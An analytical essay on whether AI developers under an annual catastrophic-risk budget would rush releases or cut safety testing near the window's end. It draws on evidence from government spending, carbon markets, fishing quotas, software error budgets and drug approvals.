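Some of the year-end pressure may come from sellers. Baumann and Klymak (2022) found that British embassies in every country spend more than usual at the end of the UK fiscal year. The embassies also spend more when local firms' fiscal years end. Their money doesn't expire on those dates, so the likelier cause is that local firms are trying harder to sell.

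Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found the same kind of timing among manufacturing firms. Their sales are higher at the end of their fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. This pattern is separate from ordinary seasonal changes in sales, such as those around Christmas.

This can happen even when no budget expires. Oyer attributes it to the thresholds in many salespeople's and executives' pay schemes. Suppose a salesperson gets a $20,000 bonus for selling $1 million in a year. With $950,000 sold by mid-December, one more sale of $50,000 earns the whole bonus, so it is worth offering a discount or persuading a customer to order early. A colleague who has sold only $500,000 has no realistic chance of the bonus, and would do better to hold December's orders until January, when they count towards the next one.

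Customers who move their orders up to December don't order in January, which would help explain the weak start to the year. Firms do seem to use discounts. In Oyer's earlier working paper, *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, average prices in many industries are substantially lower towards the end of the fiscal year, but not by enough to explain all the extra sales.

An agency's budget and the sales total that counts towards a bonus both reset on a known date. The end of a period can therefore cause a rush even if nobody loses an unspent balance, as long as somebody's pay depends on the total for that period.

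### What the model needs

Liebman and Mahoney's explanation for the rush requires four conditions, and weakening any of them should make the rush smaller.

- Expiry: the holder loses whatever it hasn't used by the deadline. In the example, an agency that could keep its money after two low draws would stop buying once a purchase was worth less than the same money next year.
- Uncertainty: the holder doesn't know how much it will need later, and can't easily get more if the need turns out to be large. An agency that knew its needs would be equal in both halves would spend 50 in each. One that could count on emergency funding would have less reason to keep a reserve.
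- Control over timing: the holder can move spending from one part of the period to another. Agencies can do this with building repairs but not with salaries.
- Low-value uses that the holder still prefers to nothing: each further purchase is worth less than the one before, but is never worthless or harmful to the holder. With a logarithm, the last unit always adds something, so the agency never returns any money. If the purchases beyond some point brought the agency more trouble than benefit, it would stop there and let the rest expire.

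## Would an AI developer spend leftover risk as an agency spends leftover money?

A developer probably would spend its leftover risk if it had something to spend it on. A fixed-window risk budget expires by design, and a developer would have good reasons to keep part of it in reserve until late in the year. The spending model's other two conditions are more doubtful, because a developer can't finish an AI model on demand and has no use for risk in itself. Nobody has watched a developer work under such a budget, so the argument rests on theory and invented numbers.

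### The release rule

A developer that is deciding whether to release a model weighs its gain against two costs. If the model causes a catastrophe, some of the harm falls on the developer. The release also uses up allowance that the developer could have kept for a later model. It releases if

b > s·r·H + μ·r.

Here b is the developer's private benefit from the release, r is the probability that the release causes a catastrophe, and H is the harm the catastrophe would do to everyone, in dollars. The developer takes only a share s of that harm into account. The shadow price of the allowance is μ.

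Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and a model carries a 0.1% risk of causing one. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer counts 5% of it, as a company worth $500 billion would if it stood to lose everything in the catastrophe and ignored everybody else's losses, it counts $0.5 billion. Releasing the model would earn the developer $2 billion.

In June, allowance is scarce. Suppose the June release's 0.1% risk would use allowance the developer needs for an autumn release that carries the same risk and is worth $3.5 billion. The developer would bear $0.5 billion of expected harm from either release, so giving up the autumn one would cost it $3 billion. With its own expected harm added, the June release would cost $3.5 billion and earn $2 billion, so the developer holds it back.

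By December the autumn model has not appeared, 0.4% of the allowance is left, and nothing else will be ready before the 31st, so the shadow price is now zero. The same release costs the developer $0.5 billion and still earns $2 billion, so the developer releases the model, although the expected harm to society is still $10 billion.

The price falls to zero only if the leftover risk covers everything the developer might want to release before the deadline. If five such models were ready and there was room for only four, the last 0.1% would still be worth something. But the developer could release four of them, earning $8 billion and imposing $40 billion of expected harm.

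Without a budget, the developer would have released the model in June too, because $2 billion is more than $0.5 billion. In the middle of the year, the budget works like a tax of $3 billion on every 0.1% of risk. In December, the tax is zero as long as there is slack. Aligning the developer's choices with society's interests would take a tax of $9.5 billion, which is higher than even the June tax. That figure leaves out whatever users gain from the model beyond what they pay for it. If they gained more than $8 billion, the December release would be worth making.

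Using up leftover risk can also do much more damage than spending leftover money. An agency that spends a dollar on useless furniture in September wastes about a dollar, and in Liebman and Mahoney's model, the agency and Congress agree on what each purchase is worth. A developer keeps most of the gain from a release while most of the harm falls on other people, and in this example the expected harm is five times the gain.

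### Safety work in December

The same price affects how much a developer spends on making a model safer. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion and the developer would release it in June or December. A $300 million programme of tests and fixes would cut its risk from 0.10% to 0.06%.

In June, the cut saves 0.04% of allowance, worth $1.2 billion, and avoids $0.2 billion of the harm that the developer counts. The programme is worth $1.4 billion to the developer, nearly five times its cost. In December, the saved allowance would expire, so the programme is worth $0.2 billion to the developer, who skips it. It is worth $4 billion to society in either month.

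| Decision | June, at $3 billion per 0.1% | December, at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model that earns $2 billion and carries 0.1% risk | Costs $3.5 billion, so the developer waits | Costs $0.5 billion, so the developer releases |
| Spend $0.3 billion to cut risk from 0.10% to 0.06% | Worth $1.4 billion, so the developer runs the tests | Worth $0.2 billion, so the developer skips them |

The testing programme would just break even at a price of $0.25 billion per 0.1% of allowance, so a small price would be enough to save it. Holding back the $2 billion model would take $1.5 billion per 0.1%.

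The AI Futures Project expects that a limit on risk would give companies a reason to coordinate on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower each company's measured risk. The limit would also give them a reason to pay for expensive monitoring. Under the release rule, nearly all of that incentive comes from the shadow price, so it would be weak in any month when allowance is plentiful.

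### Why a developer would keep a reserve

The expiry condition holds whenever the authority writes it into the rules. Developers could have even more reason to use their full allowance if low use one year led to a smaller allowance the next. The AI Futures Project describes one option in which the authority sets the risk target at the level the United States could achieve by acting alone, then adjusts it as evidence comes in. The adjustments it mentions respond to what China does, but if every developer used only 0.6% in a year when 1.0% was allowed, that would also be evidence about what is achievable. A developer that expected the authority to lower the target in response would have a reason to use the other 0.4%.

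A developer probably faces more uncertainty than an agency. An agency doesn't know what it will need in the autumn, but it knows what a contract costs once it has signed it. A developer can't tell in March whether a rival will release something in October that it has to answer, and it doesn't know how much risk a training run carries, even after committing to it. The AI Futures Project thinks companies may need contingency plans for a run that produces a more capable model than expected.

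The charge on a model already in service can also rise. The European Code of Practice requires developers to leave a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say is for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. Under a risk budget, any of these could lead the authority to raise a charge mid-year. A developer that had used its whole allowance by August would then be over the limit without making any new decision. So it would be sensible to hold back part of the allowance until the last weeks, when a late revision could no longer use it up.

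By December that reason has gone, much as an agency has nothing left to save for in September.

### A rush before expiry or after the reset

A developer with unused risk budget in December can make two kinds of release. The first is a model that was never worth the mid-year price, like the $2 billion one above. The developer has to release such a model in December or not at all, because the price goes back up on 1 January.

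The developer can also bring forward models it would have released in January anyway. If allowance is again worth $3 billion per 0.1% after the reset, finishing a January model by 31 December saves $3 billion of next year's allowance, which gives the developer a strong reason to shorten the final round of testing by a few weeks.

A developer that has used up its allowance has the opposite problem. Suppose it used the last of its 1.0% in October and finishes a $5 billion model on 1 December. It has to wait a month to release the model, losing that month's sales and perhaps some of its lead. When the new window opens, it releases the model along with anything else it has finished since October. Its releases therefore slow in autumn and surge in January. Oyer's salespeople split in a similar way, depending on how close they were to their bonus.

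The January rush seems less harmful than the December one because safety researchers get extra weeks to work on a delayed model and lose weeks on one brought forward. Gan's paper on risk ceilings allows a rough estimate of the benefit of extra time. In its scenario, a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of the danger from everything that comes later, so three months removes about 23%. A release that would carry a 0.30% risk in December would carry a 0.23% risk in March. Gan chose the 8.3% to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured the real figure.

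Gan's scenario also suggests which of the two patterns to expect, because it leaves no unused risk for a December rush. It starts from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month run at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The three companies' combined hazard begins at 0.0047 a month. At that rate, they would use up a shared yearly allowance of 1.0% in about two months. They would exceed it even if they stopped all capability research, because keeping the first models in service for a year adds about 1.8%.

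Many people think the danger is much smaller, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. If every hazard in the scenario were scaled down proportionally to a total of 5%, the companies would use less than 1.0% in the first twelve months and more than 4% in the next six. They would have some of their risk budget left at the end of the first year and run out during the second. The same yearly budget could therefore produce a rush before one deadline and a shutdown before the next, depending on how fast the technology was moving.

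### Twice the allowance within days

The developer in the earlier ledger could take on 1.4% risk within two weeks around the reset. A developer that had released nothing all year could take on 1.0% on 31 December and another 1.0% on 1 January.

That is the worst case, because a stretch of time no longer than one window can overlap at most two windows, so the risk taken in it cannot exceed twice the allowance. The excess matters less over longer stretches, because a stretch of n years overlaps at most n + 1 windows, so a developer can get at most one extra allowance.

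The doubling applies to windows of any length. If the AI Futures Project's example of 1% per month is an allowance for each calendar month, a company could take 2% in the two days around the end of a month, and three companies together could take up to 6%. Each would have to save its whole monthly allowance for the last day, which is unlikely, but the rule would allow it.

An authority that had promised no more than 1% in each calendar year would have kept its promise, but not if it had promised no more than 1% in *any* twelve months.

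### Why the date of the charge matters

So far, the authority has charged the whole risk of a model on the day of its release. That suits some kinds of risk better than others. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the monthly hazard as

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. State risk, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model in the world, and step risk, k(F), is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks.

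Slowing down spreads step risk over more months without changing the total, so a developer can take the step in whichever window has room for it. It has much less choice about when to incur state risk, because a model creates that risk while it is in service.

A developer might have 0.4% of risk left in this year's allowance on 1 December, when a model with a state risk of 0.6% a year is ready for release. If the authority counts a full year's risk on the day of release, the model has to wait until January. If the authority counts the risk month by month, the model uses only 0.05% this year, so the developer can release it in December. The model then uses 0.6% next year, just as it would if released on 1 January.

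Monthly charging therefore removes most of the reason to bring a release forward. A December launch no longer saves any of next year's allowance, and a model of ordinary riskiness can't use up much of this year's unused allowance in a single month.

A fixed end date also creates a loophole. An authority that checks only whether a model fits into the current window would approve a very dangerous one on 1 December. A model with a risk of 4.8% a year would add exactly 0.4% of risk that month. It would then use up all of the next year's allowance by the middle of March, and the authority would have to order the developer to withdraw it. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody could withdraw it.

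The developer would keep some control over state risk too. It could open a model to more users in December, or switch off an expensive monitoring system, and reverse the change in January. If it had enough unused risk budget, it could do either without exceeding the limit.

Step risk is harder to charge on the right day. If the danger lies in training a stronger model, the developer has taken most of the risk before release. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first. A ledger that charges risk at release would record a model trained in August and released in December as a December risk. A year-end surge in releases might then be mostly a matter of bookkeeping. To charge the step when it happens, an authority would have to charge training runs, and a developer can't easily fit one into the last week of the year.

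Gan assumes that each kind of risk makes up half of the total at full speed. That split was chosen for the scenario, so it is little evidence of how much of a real developer's risk could move from one window to another.

### The case against the analogy

The most basic difference is that risk is a by-product of putting models into service. An office with $100,000 left on 30 September can buy desks that evening, but a developer with 0.1% of allowance left can use it only if it has a model close to finished. Unlike the agency in the logarithmic example, a developer whose finished models are all in service would let the remaining allowance expire.

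This limits the rush to models within a fairly narrow range of value per unit of risk. In the example, these are models worth between $0.5 billion and $3.5 billion per 0.1% of risk, plus anything the developer can bring forward from January. If few models fall in that range, most of the leftover risk budget will go unused.

The two cases are still partly alike, because an agency values leftover money for what it buys, and a developer can value leftover risk allowance for letting it be less careful. Safety work takes money and time on every model, so a developer can nearly always save some of either by using the allowance to do less of that work. A rush is therefore more likely to take the form of thinner testing on a model that was already due for release than of me-too releases.

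Training a frontier model takes months, so a developer can't decide on 10 December to have one by the 31st. In the federal data, purchases that agencies plan years ahead, such as aircraft, show little surge, and developing a new frontier model is more like those purchases than like buying a desk. The last stages are more flexible. A developer with a trained model can choose within a few weeks when to stop testing. It can also widen access in stages, from a small group of testers to paying customers to everyone, and could take any of these steps at short notice before a deadline.

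Competition could also lead developers to use up the allowance long before December. A developer that waits for a better use of its allowance may lose the market to a rival, so it has more reason to release now and keep a smaller reserve. If several developers share one allowance, keeping a reserve is nearly pointless because a rival can use whatever another saves, and the likely result is a rush at the start of the year.

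A common deadline might sometimes encourage developers to save allowance instead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models developers that have agreed to slow down. It finds that breaking the agreement becomes more attractive the longer a rival takes to respond, because the firm that breaks it can build a larger lead. Separate allowances with the same reset date could create such a delay. If a developer knew that its rival had run out of allowance in October, it could release a strong model in December and face no response until January. Some developers might save allowance for that opportunity. The paper does not model this scenario, which would require developers to know each other's balances.

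Liability and reputation are the strongest deterrents to the rush because they don't reset at the end of the year. A catastrophe in February caused by a December release would still bring lawsuits, new laws and perhaps the end of the company. This is the term s·r·H in the release rule, and it is as large on 31 December as in June. If the developer counted more than 20% of the harm, it would hold back the $2 billion model even at a shadow price of zero. If it counted more than 7.5%, it would pay for the safety programme.

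Whether s gets that high depends on the size of the harm. A large company might well expect to pay for all the damage from a $5 billion accident. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so it could bear more than 20% of the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe only if it were worth more than $2 trillion. The people in charge might give the harm more weight than the company does, since they could die too. Still, liability seems likely to be weakest for the events that a catastrophic risk budget exists to limit.

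These points suggest that a surge in new frontier models is unlikely to match the one in federal procurement, which reaches nearly five times the normal weekly rate. They are much weaker evidence against developers skipping tests, ending evaluations early or widening access in the last weeks of a window.

### Understating the charge

A developer that estimates its own risk charges can understate them, which is easier than rushing. If it records 0.1% for a model whose risk is 0.3%, it saves 0.2 percentage points of allowance, worth $6 billion at the June price. In December, when it has allowance to spare, the same understatement gains it nothing.

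So the temptation to understate is strongest when allowance is scarce, which is when the release rule predicts the most careful behaviour. A developer that understated every charge this much could release models evenly through the year and finish every December at 0.9%, while really taking 2.7%, nearly three times its permitted risk. The absence of a year-end surge would then be no sign that the budget was working. (Fear of a ratchet might even tempt a developer with slack to *overstate* its charges in December, so that the regulator thought it needed the whole allowance.)

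Experts expect this problem. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, participants scored their agreement with statements from −2 to 2. The statement that companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds scored 1.44, and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of 98 statements. The statement that no reliable methods exist for estimating the risks scored 1.23. Without such methods, understatement is hard to detect, because an honest assessor's estimate could also differ from the developer's by a factor of three.

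Outside assessors would help, but the AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for low risk estimates, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand that pressure. The pressure would presumably rise and fall with the shadow price too, and be greatest in the months when a low estimate is worth the most to the company.

### Is a fully used budget still within its limit?

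Someone could accept all of this and still see no problem with using up leftover risk in December. If the authority has decided that a 1.0% risk a year is acceptable, a developer that uses 1.0% has done nothing wrong, whether it used the last 0.4% in May or on New Year's Eve. Banerjee and Raju likewise define a feasible system as one whose total risk is no greater than its budget. Established risk management also has a principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk in one place is acceptable if risk has been reduced by an equal or greater amount elsewhere. A developer with slack could argue that the risk it avoided in spring offset the risk it added in December.

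The objection would be right if the estimates were accurate, the authority had expected developers to use their whole allowance, and the timing of the risks within the year did not matter. These conditions are unlikely to hold. If they did, anyone who disliked the result should ask for a smaller allowance.

An authority that sets a limit in January doesn't know how useful the year's models will be. It may accept a 1.0% risk because it expects valuable releases, then find that they are less valuable than it hoped. Similarly, Congress could set the right budget in advance and still see the agency waste part of it. A risk that would be acceptable for a major medical advance may not be acceptable for a minor product update.

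Older safety rules address this by requiring more than compliance with a limit. Under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", an operator whose risk is tolerable but not negligible must still reduce it, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The experts in the thresholds survey supported applying this principle to AI, with a score of 0.90. It would clearly require the $300 million safety programme, which removes $4 billion of expected harm. A developer that skipped the programme in December would violate the principle even if it stayed within its risk budget.

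Errors in the risk estimates also matter more when a developer uses its whole budget. If assessors' errors are equally likely to go either way, a developer whose estimated risk is exactly 1.0% has really taken more than 1.0% in about half of all years. A developer looking for a model to fit its remaining 0.4% will exceed 1.0% more often, because it will tend to pick models with low estimates, and some of those estimates are low by mistake. The safety margins in the European code are meant to absorb such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' own frameworks often omit these margins.

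The errors could be larger if several developers submit models in the same three weeks, because the same assessors would have less time for each, like a contracting office in September. If they recorded a risk of 0.4% for releases that carry 0.8%, the developer in the ledger would have taken 1.4% over the year while its balance showed zero.

Correlated failures are a weaker reply than they first appear. Adding the charges is cautious even if two models released in the same week share a flaw, so the limit holds. If the flaw shows itself, though, the outcome is worse, because both systems fail together and responders have to deal with both. The sum also leaves out the risk from using models together. One model might be good at finding vulnerabilities and another at exploiting them, and an assessor who looked at each alone would miss what somebody could do with both. Ziosi and colleagues describe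 methods for combining AI risks as underdeveloped, partly because of such interdependencies. Releases spread over a year can interact too, but somebody has a chance to notice the problem before the next release.

That chance to notice may be the best reason to care about timing. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models how to regulate an irreversible technology when people learn about its dangers both by using it and by waiting. In the model, holding back today is valuable because it preserves the option of stopping later if the news is bad. A developer that releases one model in March and another in September has six months of experience with the first before it commits to the second. If it releases both in the last week of December, it has to decide on the second before it has learned anything from the first, though the ledger shows the same 0.6% either way.

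## What happened to limits on pollution, fishing and software failures as their periods closed?

Limits on pollution, fishing and software failures offer a partial check on the release rule, because they ration a harm or a danger instead of money. In the first phase of the European carbon market, leftover allowances became almost worthless before they expired, yet emissions barely rose. Fishing fleets that shared a catch limit raced to use it at the start of the season, so none was left for a rush at the end. Software teams often work to a monthly limit on failures, but there seem to be no good data on when in the month they take their risks.

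### Carbon allowances that expired in 2007

The EU Emissions Trading System gives power stations and factories allowances to emit carbon dioxide, each covering one tonne. Firms can buy and sell allowances, and after each year they must surrender enough to cover what they emitted. The first phase ran from 2005 to 2007. Firms could save allowances from one year to the next within the phase but generally couldn't carry any into the second phase, which began in 2008, so the first phase was in effect a three-year fixed window with expiry.

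Firms had more allowances than they needed. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) found in *Over-allocation or abatement?* that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3% below the total that governments had allocated. Whether the surplus came from generous allocation or from firms cutting their emissions, spare allowances were useless by the end of the phase.

Until the spring of 2006 most traders expected a shortage, and an EU carbon allowance cost about €30. Then several countries published figures showing how little their industries had emitted, and in late April the price fell 35% in a single day, to €15, according to the trade publication NS Energy. The price fell by about two thirds within weeks, then rebounded before sliding slowly towards zero, according to Energy Risk's *Phase II takes shape*. In 2007 it dropped below €1. Allowances for 2008 were trading at €23.40 when the first figures for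 2007 emissions came out, according to India Environment Portal's *EU Industry Carbon Emissions Flat In 2007* (2008).

A permit to emit one tonne was therefore worth over twenty times as much on one side of New Year's Day as on the other. The spending model predicts this fall in the shadow price, which anyone could look up in the carbon market.

The price fell so low because of both the surplus and the ban on carrying allowances over from 2007 to 2008. A firm that could have kept a 2007 allowance for 2008 would have had little reason to sell it for less than €1. Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, also name the ban as one reason for the low prices, and conclude that the price no longer reflected the cost of cutting emissions.

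The collapse removed most of the incentive to cut emissions. A factory that could avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for €10 had a good reason to do so when allowances cost €30, but none when they cost €1. It also had a reason to wait, since the same cut would save more than €20 a tonne from January 2008.

### Did emissions rise?

Emissions covered by the EU's trading scheme rose by 0.68% in 2007, after adjusting for changes in the number of sites covered, while the EU economy grew by 2.8% (European Commission, 2008). The year before, emissions had risen by 0.3% and the economy by 3% (European Commission, 2007). So emissions grew slightly faster in the year when allowances were nearly free, although the economy grew slightly more slowly. The difference is so small that the weather or fuel prices could explain it. Before the official figures were complete, analysts disagreed about whether emissions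 had risen or fallen. One firm estimated a fall of 0.25%, while another estimated a rise of about 1.2% in the six largest countries.

The rise was also small compared with the surplus. A 3% gap on about 2 billion tonnes a year is roughly 60 million tonnes, so firms had about 120 million tonnes to spare by the end of 2006. Their emissions rose by only 16 million tonnes in 2007, from 2.034 to 2.050 billion, according to Agence Europe's *2007 verified emissions from EU ETS businesses up slightly*.

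Germany offers the best evidence of a late increase. Emissions from German firms in the market rose by 2% in 2007, to 487 million tonnes, according to *Despite rise in German industry's emissions in 2007*, a release by Umweltbundesamt, the country's environment agency. The agency gives an average of 479 million tonnes for the three years, which implies about 473 million in 2005 and 477 million in 2006. The increase in 2007 was thus about twice as large as the one the year before. Germany's total carbon dioxide emissions fell by 2.7% in 2007, which Umweltbundesamt attributes to warm weather, high energy prices and more renewable energy. Firms could have relaxed once allowances were cheap, but a good year for German industry would explain the rise in their emissions equally well.

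Moving emissions from January 2008 into December 2007 would be the closest equivalent to an agency's September rush, but annual totals can't show whether firms did this. Emissions fell by 3.06% in 2008, but there are other possible reasons for the fall. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione's *EU ETS emissions fall 3% in 2008* (2009), the Commission attributed it partly to the new carbon price. The economic downturn also began that year, and there were 6.5% fewer allowances.

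A surplus this large didn't produce a surge for two reasons. Power stations burn coal to meet demand for electricity, and free allowances don't raise that demand. Firms also had little backlog to release. A power station that ran less in June can't sell June's electricity in December, but an AI developer that holds back a finished model in June can still release it in December. The carbon market is therefore good evidence that the price of an expiring allowance can collapse, but only weak evidence that developers wouldn't respond to the collapse.

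Firms also learned early that there were allowances to spare. The IEA (2009), an intergovernmental energy agency, notes that allowances had a significant price for almost two years before the market recognised the surplus. That left firms a year or more to relax gradually. An AI developer might learn only in the last few weeks that it has allowance to spare.

### Why fishing boats raced

To protect a fish stock, a regulator can limit the year's total catch and close the season once the fleet reaches the limit. Boats have no individual shares under this rule, so rivals can take whatever a boat leaves in the water. In some fisheries this led to frantic, dangerous seasons called derbies. According to Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*, the most famous were for Alaskan halibut in the early 1990s.

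Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes and each catches 10 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days, and each boat lands 100 tonnes. If one skipper stays in port for a day because of a storm while the others keep fishing, the season closes after 10.1 days and the cautious boat lands only 91 tonnes.

If one skipper instead doubles the daily catch, by using a bigger boat or working the crew through the night, that boat lands 182 tonnes in a season of 9.1 days. But if all ten skippers do the same, the season lasts five days and each boat is back at 100 tonnes, with higher costs and a more tired crew. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith point out in *Slowing the race to fish* that a limit on the whole industry's catch doesn't remove the incentive to race and can make racing worse.

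Before quotas, Alaska's red king crab season lasted 4.5 days on average. Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan report in *A Safer Catch?* that nearly every crab boat set out on the first day and many made only one trip, so a boat that waited a day for better weather could miss the whole season.

The limit covered the catch but not the danger, and crews took more risks to get a bigger share of the fish. An AI developer might similarly skip safety tests to get to market before a shared allowance ran out.

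### What changed when each boat had a quota

Under individual quotas, which Americans also call catch shares, the regulator divides the limit among boats or owners in advance. In the example, each skipper could catch the boat's 100 tonnes at any time, so one who waited out the storm would lose only a day.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested whether this happened in practice. They matched 39 American fisheries that adopted quotas with similar fisheries that didn't adopt them at the same time, and compared how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each pair. On average, a fishery with quotas took about one month longer to land 80% of its catch.

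Some fisheries did not follow the average pattern. In some, older rules had already lengthened the season. In a few others, the season got shorter under quotas, which surprised Birkenbach and colleagues. These few tended to be fisheries for cheaper species that boats caught alongside more valuable ones. Crews may have rushed to catch the cheaper fish to leave time for the more valuable ones.

Red snapper landings in the Gulf of Mexico became more evenly spread over the year after quotas came in, although a fishing quota also has an annual deadline, which could have produced a late rush in place of the early one. Pfeiffer and colleagues use a concentration index that is 0 when landings are the same every week and approaches 1 when they all fall in one week, whichever week it is. The index fell from 0.72 to 0.26. A late rush on the scale of the old derby would have kept it about as high as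 before, but a small one could have occurred without being visible in the index.

Quotas also made crews less willing to go out in bad weather. Severe weather contributed to 61% of fatal vessel accidents in the United States from 2000 to 2009. *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016) examines boats that catch sablefish off the West Coast. Their average annual rate of fishing on windy days fell by 79% after quotas replaced the race.

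The Coast Guard also recorded 87% fewer safety incidents relative to the amount of fishing or a similar measure, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered*. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so better equipment or training may explain some of the drop.

Pfeiffer and colleagues later extended the study to eight fisheries. Where they could, they compared boats under new quotas with boats in a similar fishery whose rules hadn't changed much.

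| Fishery | Days open before quotas | Days open after | Change in rate of high-wind trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | About −40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16.4 | 229 | About −44%, with no suitable comparison fishery |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 | 93 | No clear change |
| Gulf red snapper | 99 | 365 | About −35%, together with grouper and tilefish |
| Gulf grouper and tilefish | 365 | 365 | Included in the figure above |
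| Atlantic scallops | 365 | 365 | About −24% |
| West Coast Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | No clear change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 | 365 | More than +50% |

The sablefish estimate is only about half the size of the earlier one, but it is still large. It also has support from an unusual transition period. For six years, a short derby opened the season, and a "mop-up" season with individual limits followed. The same boats therefore worked under both rules in the same year. In the mop-up seasons, the rate of high-wind trips was about 70% lower than under the old rules. (Most boats had only enough quota left for one or two trips, so they could afford to be choosy about the day.)

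For two years before the scallop fishery adopted individual quotas, its boats shared a separate limit for each quarter. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimate that the expected revenue needed for a boat to set out in high wind was about $2,300 when anyone could fish, $1,500 under the quarterly limits and $6,000 under individual quotas. The shorter periods seem to have made crews slightly more willing to take risks, though many boats also left the fishery in those years, which makes the comparison less reliable.

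The groundfish result is weaker evidence against quotas than it looks, because boats in that fishery had never raced. Each boat already had its own limit for every two-month period, and fishing was spread through the year. Among these fisheries, that arrangement is the closest to an AI developer having its own allowance for a short fixed window, but Pfeiffer and colleagues don't report whether boats rushed at the end of each two months. They think the two-month limits made boats spend more days at sea than necessary, and that many crews under quotas hurried to get to other fisheries where they still had to race. They are also cautious about the increase because groundfish boats and the comparison boats were already on different trends.

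### Error budgets in software

A software team faces a mild version of the choice an AI developer would face under a risk budget, because releasing new features can break the service. Google's chapter *Implementing SLOs* describes how a team can set a reliability target below 100% and treat the gap as an error budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, a target of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime.

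A team can also count failed requests. With a 99.9% success target, a service that gets 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget. Google says changes are the leading source of outages. In one of its examples, a bad release at an imaginary company fails every request for four hours and uses 13% of the four-week budget, while a database failure uses 65%. But the company has two or three bad releases a year and only one database failure every five years, so bad releases use more of its budget over time.

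When a team uses up its error budget, it may freeze certain changes or work only on reliability until the service is back within its target. If a service is meeting its target with little manual work and happy customers, Google suggests that the team might relax its release process and ship faster, or move engineers to a service that needs them more. The method thus allows teams to use slack to take more risk, which is reasonable when the harm is a few minutes of downtime but would be a strange rule when the harm is a catastrophe.

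Google says a calendar month or quarter fits business planning, but halfway through it the team has to guess how much traffic, and so how much budget, it will have for the rest. Google considers a rolling window closer to what customers experience, since they still remember an outage on the 31st when the new month begins. It generally prefers a rolling window of four weeks, which always contains the same number of weekends. Nobl9, which sells software for tracking these targets, explains in *Using Calendar-Aligned SLOs for Uptime Reporting* that a team regains budget over time in a rolling window but only at the reset in a calendar window.

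No published data seem to show whether teams release more changes, or riskier ones, as a calendar window closes. Codemia's *SLOs and Error Budgets in Practice* gives one anecdote of the opposite pattern. A team with a monthly error budget would use it up in the first week with a bad release, freeze releases for the rest of the month and then ship the whole backlog on the first of the next. Outages clustered at the start of each month. This fits the expectation that a developer with no allowance left would be likely to rush after a reset, but it is one person's account of one team, without figures.

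Error-budget records might not show a late rush even if one happened, because the budget counts only actual failures. Five reckless releases on the 30th use none of it if all five work. A researcher would need to look at the releases themselves and how carefully the team had tested them. An AI risk budget has to count estimated risk in advance, because a freeze on releases after a catastrophe would come too late.

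### Shared and individual allowances

| Limit | Who holds the allowance | Slack or scarce near the end | When activity bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon market, 2005 to 2007 | Each firm, with trading | Slack | No clear bunching in the annual data |
| Shared catch limit | The whole fleet | Used up, so the season closes | At the start |
| Individual fishing quota | Each boat or owner | Varies | More evenly spread, on average |
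| Software error budget, calendar month | Each service | Varies | No data, and one anecdote of a rush after the reset |

Fishing provides by far the strongest evidence here, and it shows a race at the start of the period. Boats that shared a limit saved nothing for later, which supports the earlier point that AI developers sharing one allowance would have little reason to keep a reserve. An authority worried only about a December rush could prevent it by having all developers share one allowance, but this would probably cause a worse rush in January.

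A shared allowance would also weaken the incentive to make models safer. The $300 million safety programme in the earlier example was worth buying in June mainly because it saved allowance worth $1.2 billion. If three equal developers shared one allowance, two thirds of that saving would go to the other two. The developer that paid for the programme would get $0.4 billion from the saved allowance and $0.2 billion from the lower risk to itself. That $0.6 billion would still justify the $300 million programme, but not one that cost $700 million, which a developer with its own allowance would buy.

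Individual allowances stop developers racing to use up a shared one, but they also make a late surge possible, because each developer can keep a reserve and may have some left near the end. The fishing evidence is somewhat reassuring about the size of that surge, since boats with their own quotas mostly spread out their fishing. But a boat can often get a better price by landing fish when other boats aren't, whereas an AI developer may lose customers by releasing a model after its rivals. Developers with their own risk quotas would therefore still race for the market, much as groundfish crews with secure quotas still hurried off to catch crab.

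## Do calendar deadlines make safety review worse? The evidence from drug approval

Drug regulators approve far more drugs at the end of the year and just before review deadlines than at other times. The drugs they approve then also seem to cause more harm later, although it is less certain that haste is the reason. This matters for an AI risk budget because somebody has to estimate the risk charged to it. Independent assessors have no leftover allowance to use up, but if they still rush before a deadline, their estimates will be less accurate just when developers are most eager to release.

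### The December surge

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 drug approvals in the United States between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 in the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15.07% of the American approvals, about twice the average for the other months, and 21.06% of approvals elsewhere, nearly three times the average. Its share of the two samples combined was 18.64%.

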